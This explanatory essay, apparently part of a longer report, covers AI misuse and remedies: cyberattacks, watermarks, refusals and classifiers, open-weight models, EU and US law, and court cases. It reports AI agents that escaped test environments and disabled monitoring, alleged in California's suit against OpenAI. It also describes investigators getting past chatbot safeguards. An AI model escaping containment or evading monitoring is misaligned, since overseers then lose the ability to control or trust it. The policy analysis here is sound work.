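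The cases suggest that AI is doing more of the work in cyberattacks. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of an intrusion in which AI had done 80–90% of the work, but they knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out entirely on its own. In most of the operations Anthropic later reported, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

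It is harder to tell whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging overall. Reported attacks have increased, but this may be partly because defenders are noticing more of them. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money, but that it played only a limited part in the growth of data theft. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which see only their own users' activity and decide which cases to publish.

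### Fears of mass-casualty attacks

The most serious fears concern weapons that could kill many people. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The event it examines has not happened yet.

The concern about biological weapons rests mainly on the information models can provide. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. An attacker who knew the procedure would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and researchers disagree about how much these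 obstacles reduce the risk.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research by bad actors that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, an American broadcaster. This is some evidence of attempts, but it does not show how close anyone came to making such a weapon.

### Provenance records and watermarks

Transparency works differently here, because whoever makes a fake wants to hide its origin. Engineers have tried to record that origin in the file itself.

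A provenance record is data attached to a file that shows which camera or program made the file and how it was edited. The device computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the code and compare it with the signed one, and the two will not match if the file has been altered. A valid signature therefore shows that the file has not changed since a particular device signed it, but not that the scene was genuine, because a camera can photograph a screen.

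Records of a picture's origin are also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the old record, and most genuine pictures never had one. A missing record therefore proves little about whether a picture is genuine, just as a missing bias audit in New York proves little.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as slight changes to pixels or sound waves, so it can survive copying. In text, it can be a slight preference for certain words. Suppose a program secretly marks half of all possible words as "green" at each step and makes the model favour them. A person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7:

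z = (green words − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the number of words, and z measures how far the count of green words is from what chance would produce. If the model uses 140 green words, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. But if someone rewords half of the text, the count drops to about 120 and z to 2.8. Roughly one human-written text in 350 would score that high, so a platform that flagged texts at that score would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written texts it checked.

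People can also forge watermarks, which could make a genuine photograph look AI-made. The biggest weakness is that a watermark appears only if the tool adds one, so a criminal can choose a tool that doesn't, or download a model and switch the watermark off.

Signing genuine material depends less on the criminal's cooperation, because the honest party does the signing and has a reason to keep doing it. A bank or a news organisation could sign all its videos, and viewers could learn to distrust unsigned videos presented as its own. This helps only if viewers check for the signature, and it does little for the victim of a fake nude, who has no signed original to point to.

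Developers could also keep copies of everything their models produce and compare suspicious files with them. Bengio and colleagues note that this would be hard to do at scale, open to evasion and a threat to users' privacy. Detection software, which looks for signs of AI in a file without relying on a record or watermark, performs about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on researchers' usual test sets.

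### What labels do to belief

Warning labels have helped only a little in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed almost four-fifths of the fakes.

Knowing that content is AI-generated does not necessarily make it less persuasive either. Bengio and colleagues conclude that labelling such content has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, which makes sense if people respond to the argument and not to who wrote it. A label also does not show whether the content is true, since both people and AI systems can write accurate or false content.

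Labels may also lead people to trust frauds that don't carry them. Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos, of which 800 are genuine, 180 are harmless AI videos and 20 are frauds. If every honest creator labels AI videos and no fraudster does, 820 videos have no label. A viewer who assumes that videos without a label are genuine will be wrong about all 20 frauds.

Labeling sexual images as AI-generated does not address their main harm. Grok posted its images openly, so viewers could already tell they were AI-generated, but this did not protect the people shown in them.

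### Openness helps both sides

The same information about a software flaw can help people attack systems or defend them. In a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. A company can use such a system to find flaws and repair them, but an attacker who finds them first can exploit them. Defenders also have to repair every affected system, because an attacker needs only one that is still unrepaired.

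Publishing details of attacks involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic says it shares cases so that other developers can recognise similar patterns, but attackers can read the same report and learn how the company noticed the attacks. Developers can reduce this problem by sending technical details privately to other companies and the authorities, which Anthropic says it also does. Private disclosure may prevent more harm than a public notice, although outsiders can't check it.

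### When a usage policy is enforceable

AI companies set ethical limits for customers in usage policies, which prohibit fraud, cyberattacks and other abuses. A criminal will ignore the policy unless the company can detect a violation, link it to a user and impose a penalty that matters.

During the Grok episode, X's policy relied on punishing individual users for images that its own software made. At the start of January, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, Indonesia Tribune reports. But Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute. If a moderator needed one minute to judge each image, checking 3 million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year. Blocking the feature requires one decision by the company.

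Anthropic was able to enforce its policy against the 832 accounts because it could see how they used Claude, but it could not see how the Pentagon used it. The company must also be willing to enforce its rules, even when the prohibited use is popular or profitable. Limiting Grok's image feature to subscribers may make users easier to trace through payment records, but a paying user can still make an abusive image.

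### Spotting fakes and calling back

Most people are poor at recognising fakes. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of about 56%. The margin of error included 50%, so people may have done no better than guessing. Bengio and colleagues cite newer studies in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and people mistook an AI model for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation.

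There is little evidence that teaching people to spot AI-generated fakes works. People who know about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as anyone else. The clues a course teaches, such as odd hands or a flat voice, may also disappear with the next model.

A better approach is to use procedures that work even if the fake is perfect. An employee who gets an urgent call that sounds like the finance director can hang up and ring the director on a number the company already has, without having to judge whether the voice is real.

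Suppose a company receives 100 fraudulent calls with cloned voices. If staff judge the calls by ear and believe 80% of them, 80 succeed. If staff instead call back 90% of the time and believe the caller otherwise, only 10 succeed. Perfect voice cloning would raise the first number to 100 but leave the second at 10.

Fraudsters create urgency so that staff will skip calling back. A company can make calling back easier by refusing to pay any new account until someone has recorded the call, and by never punishing staff for delaying a real director's request. Families can similarly agree on a secret word. But these procedures only protect people who are about to act on a request, so they don't help someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude, or a voter who is watching a false video.

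### Refusals and misuse classifiers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, partly by collecting attempts to get around the refusals and training models to resist them. This has made models harder to misuse, but people keep finding new ways around the refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that one public project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Most developers therefore add misuse classifiers, separate programs that check requests, answers or both and block any that look harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate these filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some deliberate attacks. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block requests for prohibited activities such as making ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

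An independent test shows that these defences are far from complete. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each system's safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them every time and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. Four tests by determined investigators do not show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, or how many would give up at the first refusal. The companies generally responded that they would continue to improve their safeguards.

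Persistence matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 80% of the rest. If the two fail independently, only 2% of attempts get through. But someone who can try 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The real chance could be higher, because a method that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

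Stricter classifiers can block legitimate work, because security staff who look for weaknesses in their own company's network ask many of the same questions as attackers. Most users are innocent, so most flags may be false, as with the sepsis alerts. A classifier that blocks every suspicious request could therefore slow defenders down more than criminals.

### Bans, identity checks and staged access

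Account bans reduce the number of attempts. If the company in the example above bans the attacker after five attempts, the chance of success falls from 64% to about 10%. But the attacker can open another account or move to another company's model, so the number of bans does not measure how many attacks they prevented.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, and they let a company give trusted users more freedom. Anthropic has a verification programme for riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence, so that people who defend systems can keep using its models for that work. But any such check verifies the account holder, who may not be the person typing. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the victim's identity would not have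 stopped them, but monitoring the key for a sudden change in use might have.

Staged access means giving a powerful model to a few users before releasing it more widely. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model could do in a cyberattack, to prepare safeguards before its general release. A restricted release can also give software companies time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same model.

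Some evidence suggests that restricting access works, but it is weak. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the eight months its report covers. However, it also credits safeguards that reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so it is unclear how much restricting access contributed. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and attackers did serious damage with its less capable models.

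### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures depend on a company that runs the model and can monitor its users or refuse to serve them. No company does this when someone runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer.

| Measure | Evidence when a company runs the model | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Investigators got past the safeguards in all four GAO tests | Users can train the model to stop refusing |
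| Misuse classifiers | Reduce misuse but remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks | Users can leave them out |
| Account bans | Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year, with an unknown effect on attacks | There is no account to ban |
| Identity checks | Criminals can use stolen access | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| Staged access | Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, but they had other safeguards too | Public release ends it |

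Releasing an open model is also irreversible. Websites that host models can remove them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual users, but determined users can find a copy elsewhere. A developer that later discovers a problem can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses that work on similar closed ones.

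Openness also has large benefits. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, speakers of less common languages can adapt it, and independent researchers can look for faults the developer missed. Many defenders of open models therefore want to judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This is a reasonable standard for a single release, but small additions can accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, together they raise it by 63%.

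Some protection can remain after a model is downloaded if developers limit what it learns in training. For example, an image model trained without pictures of nudity is harder to turn into a nudification tool. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering the training data as a promising way to make open models resist tampering. Filtering works better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours, and it is expensive and prone to mistakes on huge datasets. Developers can leave out nude images without making a model much worse at drawing landscapes, but they can hardly leave out everything a hacker might use, because most of it is ordinary programming.

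For cyberattacks, restricting the best models therefore mainly gives defenders more time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones, and in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that gap holds, restricting a model with a dangerous new skill gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill. How much that helps depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

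## What do laws require of these remedies, and who pays when they fail?

A law can require an organisation to adopt a particular remedy (a procedural duty) or to achieve a result (an outcome duty). Under a procedural duty, a bank might have to assign someone to check every loan refusal. With an outcome duty, it would face penalties for wrongful refusals but could decide how to prevent them. Liability, which makes someone bear the loss after harm occurs, works much like an outcome duty.

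### The EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes such as hiring, lending and welfare, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work.

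The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog.

| Article | What it requires | Must the remedy work? | Applies from |
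|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known limits | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, but nobody has to test whether they do | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers design systems so that people can oversee them | Oversight must be "effective", with no minimum success rate | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 15 | Systems reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and keep to it | Yes, but the Act sets no figure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
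| 26 | Deployers assign trained overseers with authority, monitor the system and tell people it is being used on them | The people and procedures must exist | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 27 | Public bodies and some companies, including lenders, assess the risks to people's rights before first use | No pass mark | December 2027 |
| 50 | Providers tell people they are dealing with AI and mark AI-made content; deployers label deepfakes | Marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible | August 2026 |
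| 86 | Deployers explain the system's role in a harmful decision to the person affected | The explanation must be clear and meaningful, but the decision can stand | August 2026 on paper |

Of these seven articles, only Article 50 has much practical effect in December 2026. Even under that article, providers whose content generators were already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks.

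The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so someone refused a loan today would probably struggle to use it.

Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties. If a private bank installs a loan model in November 2027, the duties will apply only if the model's design later changes significantly. The bank therefore has a reason to buy early and to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities are not exempt and must comply by August 2030.

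The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing on the timetable, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay leaves the underlying problem in place. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also complain that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

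### What Article 14 accepts as oversight

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system.

These all describe what an overseer can do rather than how often the overseer succeeds. The Act requires a provider to assess in its technical documents which oversight measures the system needs, but it does not require a trial with real reviewers or set a share of errors they must catch. Read literally, the Act would let a provider deal with automation bias by putting a warning in the manual. The physicians who received a failing AI's advice on heart sounds could overrule it, but they often followed it.

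Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. But if the second person tends to trust the first, the pair could satisfy the rule while catching little more than 60%.

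The unfinished standards could help fill the gap in evidence, for example by requiring providers to plant known errors and report how many of those errors trained reviewers found.

### Where the EU changed what it asks for

The regulation that postponed these duties also created one that depends on results. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers tools intended for this purpose, as well as general tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

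Under the regulation's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Providers must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. If this rule had applied during the Grok episode, X could not have met it by pointing to its warnings to users. X could still have argued over what "sufficiently" means, but the dispute would have been about how many images the safeguards stopped.

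The EU, by contrast, loosened its rule on staff training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU made the change because it concluded that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. A company that runs a course nobody learns from would have had trouble meeting the old requirement, but could probably meet the new one.

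The regulation also makes bias easier to measure by letting more organisations process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Most of New York's published hiring audits were incomplete because this kind of data was missing. However, the regulation does not require anyone to collect it.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire and publishes the result. The questionnaire places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. A system with brief, reversible effects is at the lowest level. At the top two levels, a person has to make the final decision.

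Departments must also test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. The directive covers systems that only assist an official, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone sign off each output. Employers in New York can avoid Local Law 144 in a similar way, by giving software less weight in their decisions.

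The directive requires monitoring of outcomes, which ties it more closely to results than a notice would. But it sets no maximum error rate or disparity, and because it is an internal government rule, it does not apply to private companies.

### American state laws

State laws on AI in employment differ mainly in whether they apply to a tool's effects or to the intentions behind it. The difference matters when a hiring tool selects women at 60% of the rate for men, for no good reason, and nobody meant it to.

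- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. The employer's good intentions would be no answer. It must also notify workers that it uses AI.
- **Texas** brought in a law in the same month that prohibits AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It states that unequal results are not enough to prove intent, so the tool would not break this law, although it might break others.
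- **California** adopted rules in October 2025 that make testing for bias relevant evidence when an applicant sues. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it.
- **Connecticut** has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

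California's approach is a useful compromise. An employer that tested its software, found a problem and ignored it would get little credit for the test. Under Local Law 144, the same employer could publish the result and keep using the software.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering decisions about loans, housing and health care as well as jobs. The 2024 text required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

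### Two cases that ended

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. This contradicted another page of the airline's website, and Air Canada refused the claim. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as if it were a separate legal entity.

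In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that liability can be simple to establish when a customer has a screenshot of the error and a bill for the loss.

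Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Over five days, it matched a single suspect more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country. The FTC also said that false matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

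Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December 2023, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had built from them. If Rite Aid later uses a similar system, it must test and monitor the system, and it has an outcome duty to stop using it if it cannot control the risks to customers. The customers who had been wrongly accused got no money from the settlement.

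### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He first sued the company in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

Workday argued that employment discrimination laws did not apply to it because it only sold software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument at an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). These laws also cover an employer's agents, and the court held that Workday could be an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants.

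The court tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they didn't intend it. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. The court did dismiss Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination, leaving claims that the software had unequal effects.

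HR Dive reports that in March 2026 the court held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants. In June it let claims under California law continue because Workday could be directly liable for its own part in hiring, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, and proving that it does may be difficult. In May the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, because lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the tests remained protected even though a public fact sheet mentioned them. Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. The court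 also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which Workday did not control, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November, the company asked the court to break up this group and to refuse wider group claims on race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that employers made the decisions. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because most applications end in rejection or silence, and it does not show that the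 rates were equal. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The claims in the complaint are so far only allegations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta as saying that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

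Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by the community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the attack, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

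OpenAI replies that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the return of money and profits, and orders to change OpenAI's practices. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once for each defendant would bring it to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while counting a million misled users the same way would bring it to $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the money, since a court could require better isolation of agents before the next test.

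### The case for judging results

Outcome duties and liability give organisations a reason to use whatever reduces harm. A bank that would have to pay for wrongful refusals can choose between explanations, a second reviewer and a simpler model, and has a reason to drop whichever don't work. It usually knows more about its own system than a legislator does. A procedural rule, by contrast, can keep a useless remedy in place for years because everyone has already paid for it.

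Liability also discourages organisations from blaming the machine or one another. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's error, and Workday may have to share liability with employers.

Companies have too little incentive to fix errors if few victims claim compensation. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose $650 each, and only ten sue and win. The customers lose $650,000 but the company pays $6,500, so a $50,000 repair would cost it more than the claims. Group claims can close this gap, which is why the March hearing in the Workday case matters to both sides.

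A legal duty to achieve an outcome also needs an agreed way to measure it. In the COMPAS dispute, a rule of equal false positive rates would have required a different system from a rule of equal predictive value. A careful organisation can also have a bad result by chance, particularly if it makes few decisions.

### Why proof and delay weaken liability

Moffatt could prove his loss with a screenshot, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether software scored the application, let alone whether a younger person with the same record would have passed. In the Workday case, the company says even the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it.

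Legislators can make it easier to prove a claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone who lost a job or a loan because of bias.

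Fear of liability can also make organisations less open. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep the results confidential. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, so other companies may publish less about their failures. Legislators could counter this by giving companies credit for tests they publish and act on, or by penalising concealment more heavily than the fault.

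Payment comes late, if it comes at all. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against him. Rite Aid was bankrupt by the time of its settlement, more than three years after it had stopped using face recognition. A company that cannot pay has little to fear from a large judgment, and compensation does little for someone who has died or whose intimate images are already circulating. Procedural duties are better suited to such harms because a regulator can enforce them before anyone is hurt, provided the procedure prevents the harm.
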